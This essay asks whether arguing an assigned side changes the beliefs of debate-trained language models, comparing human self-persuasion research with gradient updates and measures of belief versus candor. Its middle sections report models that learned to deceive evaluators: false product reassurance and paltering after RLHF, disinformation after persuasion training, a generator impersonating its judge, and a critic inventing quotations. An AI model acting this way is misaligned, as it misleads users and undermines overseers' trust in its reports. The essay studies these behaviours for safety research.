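# Whether human belief change from advocacy transfers to AI debaters trained by gradient descent

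## What is being compared, and what counts as a change of belief

People who have to argue for a position often end up closer to it. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when arguing for a position, or preparing to, changes a person's own belief. For example, suppose a student doubts that her city should abolish bus fares, but her debating coach tells her to argue that it should. She spends two evenings gathering arguments and gives the speech. A week later, she rates the idea more highly than she did at the start.

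A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Researchers give one a science-fiction story and ask why the family in it is travelling. It answers that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets. The researchers then train the model on speeches arguing that the family is after money, an answer it would reject if asked directly. The model may drift toward that answer, as the student drifted toward free buses. If it does, the question remains, as with the student, whether the belief has changed or only the willingness to report it.

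### Debate with assigned answers

Speeches of this kind come from AI debate, a method for supervising systems that know more than the people who check them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. The paper presents this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

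In that first version each agent chose its own answer, and both could choose the same one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned the answers instead. Two copies of one model debated reading-comprehension questions, with one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The example of the missionaries and the money comes from one of these debates.

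A debater has to defend its assigned side, whatever answer it would give on its own. This is why it can be compared with the student, who did not pick her side either. Debate training rewards a model according to the judge's confidence in its assigned side while an opponent argues the other, so the model learns to make speeches that persuade the judge. In consultancy, a single model argues to the judge unopposed. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training and found no such trend for consultancy, which gives developers a reason to train models to debate.

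### What a weight update does

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its probabilities. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. The simplest kind of training takes a prompt, say the story with an instruction to defend "money", together with a speech y that the trainers want, and computes a loss:

L = −log π(y | x)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the speech and grows as the speech becomes less probable. Since a speech consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is in practice a sum with one term for each token. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it:

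θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. From here on, "weight update" means this lasting shift in the weights. Arnesen and colleagues started with this loss and then used one that compares two speeches for the same side, but both losses change the weights through gradient steps.

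Suppose that at one point in the trained speech only two next words are possible, "money" with probability 0.2 and "missions" with probability 0.8, and the speech uses "money". The loss for that word is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The push on each word's score equals the target minus the current prediction, which is +0.8 for "money" and −0.8 for "missions". If one step moved each score by half that amount, the probability of "money" would rise to about 0.36 and the loss would fall to 1.03. (A real step moves the scores only through the weights, and usually by much less.) The push shrinks toward zero as the probability of "money" approaches 1. The calculation does not depend on whether the family is really travelling for money.

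All of this concerns the prompt in the training data. For the comparison with the student, what counts is a different prompt, x′: the same story followed by a plain question. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives the effect of a single small step:

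Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the gap between prediction and target on the trained example. A adjusts for the fact that probabilities must sum to one. K compares the model's gradients at the two prompts, so it measures how much a weight change that alters the output at x also alters the output at x′. The loss determines G, but K depends on the model and all its earlier training, so training two models with the same loss on the same speech can change their answers to the plain question by different amounts.

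The thesis illustrates this with handwritten digits. One step of training on a picture of a 4 made a classifier more likely to call a 9 a "4" and barely changed its answers for a 0. In an experiment closer to the present case, Ren fine-tuned small language models, of up to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 questions with good replies, and tracked the probability that a model would answer one question with the reply to another. That probability rose throughout training, although the reply did not fit the question. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a possible explanation of some fabricated answers, but call it hypothetical.

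A debate prompt and a plain question about the same story share more than 10,000 tokens of text and may differ only in a line of instruction. K between them may still be small, because K measures similarity by the model's gradients, and the model may respond very differently to "defend this answer" and "is this answer right?". So K has to be measured and can't be inferred from the shared text.

Text in the prompt can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, which is called an in-context effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define it as the change from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c), where c is the text accumulated in the conversation. They had pairs of assistants take opposite sides on moral dilemmas and safety questions and try to convince each other, then measured a 54.7 percent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs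 and a 24.9 percent shift in Claude Sonnet 4's. Each assistant had also read its opponent's case, so the figures combine the effect of arguing with the effect of reading opposing arguments. Deleting the transcript removes the shift and leaves p(y | x) exactly as it was. A student's preparation for a debate can't be deleted this way, but a model's in-context effects can be cleanly separated from the effects of training if the test for carry-over (a change that debate training causes in answers outside debate) takes place in a new conversation with no debate in it.

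### Belief and candor

"Belief" has a functional sense here. A model's belief is what it treats as true across questions, settings and internal measurements, and the word carries no claim about experience. Candor is how far the model, asked plainly, reports what it represents as true, including how unsure it is. Training could change either one alone. Suppose that before training the model represents "money" as 20 percent likely and reports 20 percent. With invented figures, the four possible outcomes are these:

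| Belief | Candor | Probability represented | Probability reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Intact | 20% | 20% |
| Moved | Intact | 70% | 70% |
| Unchanged | Lost | 20% | 70% |
| Moved | Lost | 45% | 70% |

Three of these cases produce the same report of 70 percent, so the reports alone can't distinguish them. The student's questionnaire has the same weakness, since a student who now believes in free buses and one who still doubts them but keeps up the case in front of her coach may tick the same box. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A model with a false belief needs correcting on the facts, while one that has lost candor still holds the right answer somewhere and could in principle report it. A model can lose candor without any plan to mislead, for example by learning to leave out its doubts because speeches that included doubts lost debates.

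The table leaves out a complication. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever a trigger appears. The model might represent the answer as false and give it anyway, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer counts as right. An instruction to defend a side could work in the second way, so that the model treats "money" as the correct output for that kind of prompt and not as a claim about the story. If the model also began answering "money" to plain questions, it would be hard to tell whether its belief had changed or it had stopped reporting what it believed.

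### Four measures and their faults

The most direct measure is to ask the model what it believes in a new conversation and record its answer, but this does not separate what the model believes from how candid it is. What a model says can also differ from what it does. In Geng and colleagues' debates, Claude Sonnet 4's choices of action shifted by 40.0 percent and its stated beliefs by 24.9 percent.

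Multiple-choice probabilities are a finer measure than the model's top answer. The experimenter offers "missionaries" and "money" as options and reads off the probability of each, which can reveal a move from 5 to 30 percent that leaves the top answer unchanged. But these are probabilities of outputs, and they may not match degrees of belief. When Arnesen and colleagues considered the untuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, its probabilities clustered near the extremes. An unchanged probability can also mislead. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models toward a behavior, weakened it with further training, and found that it returned faster the second time. They conclude that training can leave a lasting effect that barely shows in the visible probabilities.

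A truthfulness probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a model represents a statement as true, using the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) rather than its output. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a probe by averaging the activations for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. The difference defines a direction, and a new statement's score is its position along that direction. In the Llama and Mistral models they examined, the direction stayed much the same after ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The same probe might therefore work before and after debate training, though debate training could change the direction more.

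But a probe's reading depends on the role the model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 a script in which two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. The probe's reading swung back and forth as the model switched roles, although its weights did not change. This happened even though they had fitted the probe on prompts that reverse the right answers, so that it would not merely follow the model's behavior. They attribute the swings to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows. A probe applied in the middle of a debate speech could therefore show firm belief in the assigned side even if training had not changed the model. Probing in a fresh conversation is safer, but if training has made the debater's role the default, the probe may pick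 up the role there too.

The last measure is whether the model holds its claim when it is given counterarguments or told that the exercise is over. Smith and colleagues found that when they put Google's Gemini into an implausible scenario, one line telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. When they told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, that identity was very hard to dislodge, and they suggest that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. The test is flawed for debaters, because they practise holding a claim against an opponent. Giving way proves little either, since many models agree with whoever is talking to them. GPT-4-Turbo, before any tuning as a judge, sided with an unopposed consultant 72 percent of the time.

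### Two arguments about the human finding

One argument holds that the human finding does not transfer. On this account, the student's belief may change because she feels discomfort at having said what she doubts (dissonance) or because she infers her own attitude from watching herself argue (self-perception), and in either case she remembers having argued. A gradient step only computes the gap between two sets of probabilities and adjusts weights to narrow it. It does not compare the speech with what the model represents as true, and it leaves no memory of arguing from which the model could later draw conclusions. A capable model told to defend "money" will also already assign a high probability to a speech for "money". The gap is then small, and closing it teaches the model to argue better under that instruction. On this argument, experiments on students are no guide to what the model answers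 without the instruction.

The opposing argument accepts this description of the gradient step but draws the reverse conclusion. Psychologists need dissonance and self-perception to explain belief change because a coach cannot directly raise the probability that a student will call for free buses. Any lasting change has to come about through her own reactions. Training directly raises the probability of sentences that assert the assigned answer, and it does so in the same weights that produce the plain answers, since the model has no separate, protected store of beliefs. Unless K between the debate prompt and the plain question is close to zero, some response probabilities will change at the plain question, whether or not the model has a counterpart to discomfort. In Ren's small models, replies carried over from one question to another without any need for inner conflict.

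Both sides can accept the same equation and still disagree about the size of K between "defend this" and "is this true?", which is an empirical question. Strictly, the second argument predicts only that a model's answers will change. A model that asserts its assigned side more often may have come to believe it, or may only have become less candid.

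## How debaters are trained and what the training rewards

Developers choose the loss, and therefore the push G, but they can't set K, the similarity between the debate prompt and the plain question. They usually use two losses. First the model copies speeches somebody else wrote. Then it writes its own, and a judge's confidence determines which of them become more probable. Arnesen and colleagues followed this order in 2024. Their debater is weak by 2026 standards, but they describe both stages in enough detail to work out what each one rewards.

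### From copying speeches to comparing them

The researchers started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights. They used a version that another company had adapted to long texts, because the model had to read whole stories from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short fiction. In the supervised stage, they trained it to reproduce 2,574 debate speeches, 564 by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions with good responses so that the model would still follow instructions. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches came from 335 debates, or six speeches per debate, which matches two debaters speaking in each of three rounds. So the model presumably learned to reproduce speeches for the wrong answer as well as the right one.

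In the second stage, the model debated a copy of itself. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. One debater was the target, and it wrote two alternative speeches at each turn instead of one. The debate branched each time, so two turns produced three pairs of speeches and four complete transcripts. The judge gave its confidence in the target's side for each transcript. A second speech's score was the judge's confidence for the one transcript that contained it, and an opening's score was the average over the two that contained it. Each question was debated twice, with each side as the target once. That made six pairs per question, or 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, in each of two iterations.

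The two speeches in a pair follow the same prompt and defend the same side. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training on pairs, normally uses only the fact that one is better. Arnesen and colleagues changed it to use the size of the difference too. From the rewards r₀ and r₁ they computed how strongly the model should prefer the first speech to the second:

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ r₀ − γ r₁)

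The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant γ, which they set to 7 for debate, fixes how much a gap in the judge's confidence counts. The model's current preference depends on how far training has raised each speech's probability compared with the starting model, π_ref:

P_θ(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(β [log π(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x) − log π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)])

Training moves the model's preference between two speeches toward a target set by the judge's confidence after each one, and β, here 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from where it started. If one speech leaves the judge 90 percent confident in the debater's side and the other leaves it 40 percent confident, the model should prefer the first with probability 0.97. Confidences of 80 and 70 percent give 0.67, and so do confidences of 20 and 10 percent, even though both speeches win the debate in the first case and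 lose it in the second. An extra term, with a weight of 0.005, also raises the absolute probability of the better speech.

### What an opponent changes

After the supervised stage alone, the debater won 31 percent of its debates against other checkpoints (saved versions of the same model). After full training, it won 67 percent. Consultants also improved. The judge sided with the supervised version 36 percent of the time and with the final version about half the time. But the judge's 4-point gain mentioned earlier came only from the debaters' improvement.

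Debaters and consultants learned to persuade in different ways. The fully trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than its supervised version did. The fully trained consultant quoted 70 percent fewer than its supervised version, a barely significant drop, and 98 percent of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tried a different judge, GPT-4o, without tuning it. Debaters' success with the new judge closely tracked their success with the original one, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which may have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

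An opponent could make the judge more accurate because the judge reads a second side, or because the model learns different habits when somebody argues against it. One-turn debates separate these effects because neither debater sees the other's speech before writing, so the transcript has the same form as two consultants' speeches side by side. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with speeches from models trained as debaters than with speeches from models trained as consultants, although the difference was not significant at the last checkpoint. Reading both sides also helped. In the two-turn experiments, averaged over checkpoints, the judge was right 68 percent of the time with a single consultant, 75 percent with two consultants' speeches side by side and 77 percent with a debate.

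Consultants and debaters both had to defend the wrong answer half the time. If producing arguments for an assigned side is enough to change a model's belief, the two kinds of training should change it by similar amounts. If the two kinds of training differ mainly in the habits they teach, the models should differ in candor.

Arnesen and colleagues came close to measuring the first of these. To sort the questions by difficulty, they let the supervised model choose which answer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66 percent of the time. Repeating this test after DPO would have given some indication of whether the model's view of the stories had changed. They report the figure only for the supervised model, which they note they had not trained to answer questions. Their paper contains no before-and-after measure of what the debaters believe outside debate.

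### The reward compares speeches for the same side

Without such a measure, we can still get some idea of what to expect from the mathematics of the reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds of update for debate training: policy gradients, and objectives that keep each new model close to the previous one. DPO is of the second kind. The argument is easiest to see with policy gradients.

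Let q be the question together with its story, s the assigned side, y a speech and R the reward from the judge. The model draws y from π(y | q, s), and training tries to raise the average reward. The gradient of that average is:

E[(R(y, q, s) − b(q, s)) ∇log π(y | q, s)]

A speech that earns more than the baseline b becomes more probable, and one that earns less becomes less probable. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the speech. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible speeches for a given question and side always add up to 1:

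Σ π(y | q, s) ∇log π(y | q, s) = Σ ∇π(y | q, s) = ∇1 = 0

The same step shows that adding a constant to the reward for one side changes nothing. For example, if the judge leans toward the missionaries, two equally probable speeches for "money" might earn 0.2 and 0.4, while two for "missionaries" earn 0.7 and 0.9. If each side's average is its baseline, the speeches count as −0.1 and +0.1 on both sides. The judge's preference for the missionaries drops out because each speech is compared only with others for the same side. Any advantage a debater has when arguing the side it already believes would drop out too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models have such an advantage.

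The modified DPO uses only the difference r₀ − r₁, so a constant added to both rewards cancels exactly in every pair. In policy-gradient training, it cancels on average. With one baseline for a whole batch, a single step may make all the speeches for the favored side more likely, but these effects average out over many samples and add noise rather than a steady drift.

Supervised training raises the probability of every speech in a fixed dataset, including every sentence that asserts the assigned answer. DPO raises the probability of one speech in a pair and lowers that of the other. Because both speeches assert that the family is after money, the probability of that assertion stays roughly the same, and the model mostly learns whatever distinguishes the two speeches, such as a better quotation or a more confident tone.

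So the argument does not apply to Arnesen and colleagues' supervised stage or to the small supervised term in their DPO loss. The supervised stage used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with an initial 10⁻⁵ for DPO, but the losses differ, so these rates are only a rough guide to how much each stage changed the model. A researcher looking for a change of belief should therefore test the model before and after the supervised stage, and again after DPO.

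The argument also requires that someone other than the debater assigns the side. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the agents chose their own answers, so the answer is part of y and the reward compares "money" with "missionaries". The model then learns to give whichever answer the judge is easier to convince of, which will be the correct one if the judge is usually right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this kind of reward. It requires a debate game in which neither debater could get a higher reward by answering dishonestly when both play their best strategies, so that training leads toward honesty.

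A debater with an assigned side can't gain by changing its answer. If it has to defend "money" and admits that the missionaries are the better reading, it loses. Assigning sides protects the model's answers from the judge's errors, since the judge's preference between the answers has no effect. But the reward also does nothing to encourage a correct belief, or to restore one that the supervised stage damaged.

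### What cancels between the two sides

Training can still shift a model toward the side it argues, even when each speech is compared only with others for the same side. If speeches that flatly assert "money" usually beat ones that hedge, training makes flat assertions of "money" more probable, and the model may also become somewhat more likely to answer "money" when asked the question directly. Whether these shifts accumulate depends on how often the model argues each side.

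Suppose, for example, that a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.80, and that each training speech shifts the log-odds in its plain answers by 0.005 toward the side argued. The log-odds start at 1.386, the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20. A hundred speeches for the claim would add 0.5, raising the log-odds to 1.886 and the probability to about 0.87.

Suppose that in 10 percent of its plain answers, the model also leaves out a doubt it should mention. This habit is unrelated to either side, and each speech raises its log-odds by the same 0.005, whichever side the speech defends.

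| Speeches for the claim | Speeches against | Probability of the claim | Answers that omit a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 75 | 25 | 0.84 | 15% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.71 | 15% |

An even split leaves the belief unchanged, because each speech for the claim cancels a speech against it. The habit grows by the same amount in every row, because speeches for either side reinforce it. If real training worked like this, a debater trained equally on both sides would keep its beliefs but report them less candidly.

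The example assumes that speeches for and against the claim move the model by equal amounts, which supervised training doesn't guarantee. Each speech pushes the model with a strength equal to the gap between the target and the model's prediction. If the prompt doesn't name a side and the model's probability is 0.80, a speech for the claim pushes with a strength of 0.2 and a speech against it with 0.8. Training on an even mixture would therefore move the model toward 0.50. Naming the side in the prompt should prevent much of this, because the model can learn to expect speeches for the claim after one instruction and speeches against it after the other.

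The balance also has to hold for each claim separately. If a developer uses a thousand questions once each and assigns the correct side in half of them, the data are balanced overall, but training pushes the model in only one direction on each claim, and toward the wrong answer on five hundred of them. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this by training on both sides of every question. A developer with a limited budget might prefer twice as many questions with one side each, but the pushes on each claim would then no longer cancel, and the average would not show the difference.

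### Do persuasive speeches neglect the truth?

Training strengthens the habit in the table only if winning speeches tend to show it. Several persuasion experiments are relevant, although most have no opponent and so resemble consultancy more than debate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after. In some tests, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the speaking model produced at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change. With two open Llama models as speakers, this added 2.32 percentage points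 to the change in opinion. Supervised training on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. They report that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. One reason may be that persuasive replies contained more claims. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation for the Llama models. A speaker who makes more claims may make more mistakes without preferring false ones.

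Hackenburg and colleagues measured the models' statements, not what the models represented as true. Picking the best of 12 replies does not change the model's weights, so this method alone could not have altered its answers in another conversation. It does show what training on a reward for persuading people would favor, because the 12 candidates all argue for the same position in response to the same prompt, as do the speeches in a DPO pair.

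El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used this kind of selection to update models' weights. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote two sales pitches for each product, two campaign statements for each candidate or two social media posts about each news article. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between the two messages, and the model then trained on the one that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o afterwards compared new messages with the source material and flagged false or harmful content.

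Both versions made the messages more popular in most tests, but the rate of flagged messages also rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The same share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent for Llama. In sales, training on the winning pitches alone raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, or from about nine to about 15 of 1,024 pitches.

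The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by traits such as age and income instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average. So training on what wins can make a model less truthful, but by small absolute amounts and not every time. Because El and Zou measured only output, we also can't tell whether a model that invented a silicone case for a watch in its pitch believed the claim.

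### One experiment that measured belief as well

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded both what a model claimed and what it seemed to believe. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They studied Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that evaluators rate highly. Here the training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a simulated shop, where a customer asks whether a product has some feature and the assistant sees a table of attributes that the customer can't see. The table may list the feature as present, absent or unknown.

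RLHF greatly increased the rate of false reassurance. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the rate at which Llama-3-8b claimed it was present rose from 11.8 percent before training to 67.9 percent after. When the entry was unknown, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

To find out what the model believed, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of its answer. They then compared these probabilities with its claims to the customer, using an index defined as:

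BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a statement, y is 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and r is the correlation between the two across many cases. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly. At 1 the two are unrelated. (A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, so the sign of r has to be checked separately.)

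Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives a probability of 0.9 that each of five products has the feature and 0.1 that each of five others does. If it claims that only the first five have the feature, the index is 0. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged but the model now claims that nine products have the feature, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. If training instead raises the model's probability to 0.9 for all nine of those products, its claims match its beliefs and the index stays at 0. The index can therefore distinguish a model whose beliefs have changed from one that has stopped reporting them candidly, even when both make the same claims.

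In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model made more positive claims, especially where it gave the feature a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Of the four outcomes set out earlier, this is mainly the one where belief stays the same but candor is lost.

Training might change the model's multiple-choice answers as well as its sales talk, but here the gap between the two grew, so training did not affect both equally. A bigger problem for the comparison with debate is that the prompt included the attribute table, so the model could look up whether the feature was present whenever the table listed it. A debater defending a claim about history or medicine has no such table, and its belief has to come from the same weights that training is changing.

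Some of the habits spread, in weaker form, to tasks outside the training. An AI grader looked for paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Its frequency rose by 57.8 percent in the simulated shop where the model was trained, by 7.9 percent on BullshitEval, a separate test in which the model plays 100 different kinds of assistant, and by 4.1 percent on questions about politics. These figures are less reliable than the ones for false claims about products, because human raters often disagreed about what counted as paltering and the other misleading styles.

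### Whether an opponent removes the reward for bluffing

In a debate, an opponent who could see the attribute table would point out that the feature is missing. If the judge believes the opponent, the false claim earns no reward, and training should make such claims rarer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* with a much stronger model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which another model supplies the feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward to increase it.

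The model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. It wrote a solution in the generator role, then commented on that solution in the critic role. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. Training in both roles updated the same weights.

Without a critic, the generator learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments in which it impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this in about 90 percent of its solutions, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behavior did not become established. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without the critic. Here an opponent did remove much of the reward for bluffing, at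 least for the generator. But the generator chooses its own answer, so this result is evidence about debates in which the reward compares answers, not about what happens to a model that has to defend an assigned side.

The critic is closer to that situation, and it became less candid. One of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions and to criticize only errors that mattered. It often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by late training. By then it behaved just as it did under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution. The first prompt allows the critic to answer either "this solution is correct" or "this step is unjustified", and the policy gradient makes whichever answer earns more reward more likely. Confirming a correct solution helps persuade the judge to vote for the generator, which lowers the critic's reward.

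The critic also has no even split of sides to protect its view of solutions, because it earns reward only by turning the judge against them. The same weights present solutions as correct in the generator's role, but the generator argues only for its own solutions, and the two roles may affect the model's view by different amounts.

Training rewarded more dishonesty when the judge was weaker. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these false claims. With the stronger judge, the critic mostly pointed to skipped steps or quibbled about the wording of the problem. The researchers still had to limit the length of its comments, because in early trials it had won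 almost every time by writing at length. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

A critic that never concedes might have stopped recognizing correct solutions, or it might recognize them and attack them anyway. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so accurately. The model could therefore tell right from wrong solutions when trained to, but this doesn't show whether the adversarial critic, which came from a different training run, still could. Their main results cover accuracy, reward and the quality of the judge's verdicts, which don't separate the two explanations either. To do that, they would have to give the adversarial critic the same solutions in a new conversation, with no judge to persuade, and ask it which ones are correct.

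## The essay experiment, in people and in GPT-4o

Kenton and colleagues did not ask their critic what it believed. Since the 1950s, psychologists have had people argue for a position they reject and then asked them what they think of it. In late 2024, a team that included social psychologists tried the same procedure on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

The human results are the main reason to suspect that arguing an assigned side could change an AI debater's beliefs. How strongly they support this depends on why people's beliefs change, which psychologists still dispute.

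### One dollar or twenty

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith described the most famous of these experiments in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Each student spent an hour on dull work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that his assistant had not turned up, and offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. That participant was actually working for the experimenters. Afterwards an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable they had found the tasks, on a scale from −5 to +5. A control group answered the same question without having praised the tasks.

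| Group | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 |
| Praised the tasks for $20 | −0.05 |
| Praised the tasks for $1 | +1.35 |

The students who said the same thing as the $20 group for much less money gave the tasks the highest ratings. If people came to believe whatever they earned most by saying, the $20 group should have rated them highest. However, each average comes from only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 of the 71 participants, including some who refused the money or told the woman the truth, and they may have been the least likely to change their minds.

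Later researchers replaced the lie with a short essay and the payment with a choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) traces this history. Students usually write in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds the "high-choice" group that they are free to refuse and tells the "low-choice" group to write. Students who agreed freely can't attribute the essay to orders, just as students paid $1 couldn't attribute the lie to the money. Published studies typically find that the high-choice group's views move further toward the essay's position.

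### Three explanations

Festinger's own explanation was cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant state that arises when two of a person's thoughts conflict. The student thinks the tasks were dull, but he knows he has just told somebody they were fun. He can't take back what he said. If he received $20, the money gives him a reason for having said it, and the conflict bothers him less. With only $1 he lacks that reason, but he can still reduce the conflict by deciding the tasks weren't so bad. On this theory, the discomfort causes the change of attitude.

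Daryl Bem thought the attitude change could be explained without discomfort. In *Self-Perception* (1967), he argued that people often have only weak inner evidence about their own attitudes, so they judge themselves much as an outsider would, by what they did and in what circumstances. An outsider who hears a man praise a task will more readily conclude that he liked it if he was paid $1 than if he was paid $20, because for $20 he may have praised it for the money. Bem thought the student judges his own attitude in the same way.

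To support this, Bem described the dollar experiment to people who had not been in it and asked them to estimate one student's attitude. They gave a higher estimate for a student paid $1 than for one paid $20, as in the original results, although they could not have felt the student's discomfort. The pattern can therefore arise without discomfort, but discomfort may still have produced the original students' ratings, because a participant and an observer may reach the same answer in different ways.

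*A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* describes a later compromise, in which self-perception applies when a person's attitude is vague and dissonance applies when belief and action clearly conflict. If so, arguing could change people for different reasons on different questions. A student who has never thought about bus fares has few beliefs to contradict when she argues for abolishing them, but she may still take her own speech as evidence of what she thinks.

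An older explanation is that advocates are persuaded by their own arguments. In *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), Irving Janis and Bert King had students give an informal talk for an assigned position while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further toward the position than the listeners did. Janis and King suspected that improvising caused the difference. Someone who has to make a case searches for points in its favor, puts them in the form she finds most convincing, and spends little time on objections. When someone later asks her opinion, those points come to mind easily. Janis later called this biased scanning.

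Suppose the student with the free buses can think of four arguments for her assigned side and eight against it. After two evenings of preparation she can think of ten for it and still eight against. If her opinion follows the share of arguments that favor the policy, it moves from 33 to 56 percent. These figures are invented, but the calculation contains no discomfort and no conclusion about herself. It also doesn't matter whether she volunteered, provided that she prepares equally hard either way. (Student debaters, who prepare sides they did not choose, allow a test of this outside the laboratory.)

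This account has trouble explaining the dollar experiment. If only producing arguments mattered, students paid $20 should have changed their views as much as students paid $1. Defenders replied that the large payment might have made students suspicious or distracted them from what they were saying. They may be right, but this is an extra assumption, and the other two theories predict the difference without it.

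A gradient step has no obvious counterpart to discomfort. Self-perception has a possible counterpart if training on first-person assertions changes how the model predicts its own views. Researchers can test this by training on such assertions alone. Biased scanning has a closer counterpart, since training on speeches for one side makes that side's arguments more probable under the debate prompt. Whether those arguments also become more probable in response to a plain question depends on K, the similarity of the two prompts in the model's gradients.

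### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues set out to test the essay version with far more people than any earlier study. They based their design on an experiment by Croyle and Cooper (1983), in which 30 students, ten per group, wrote about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment found a very large effect, d = 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. Meta-analyses of the essay and related experiments had found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

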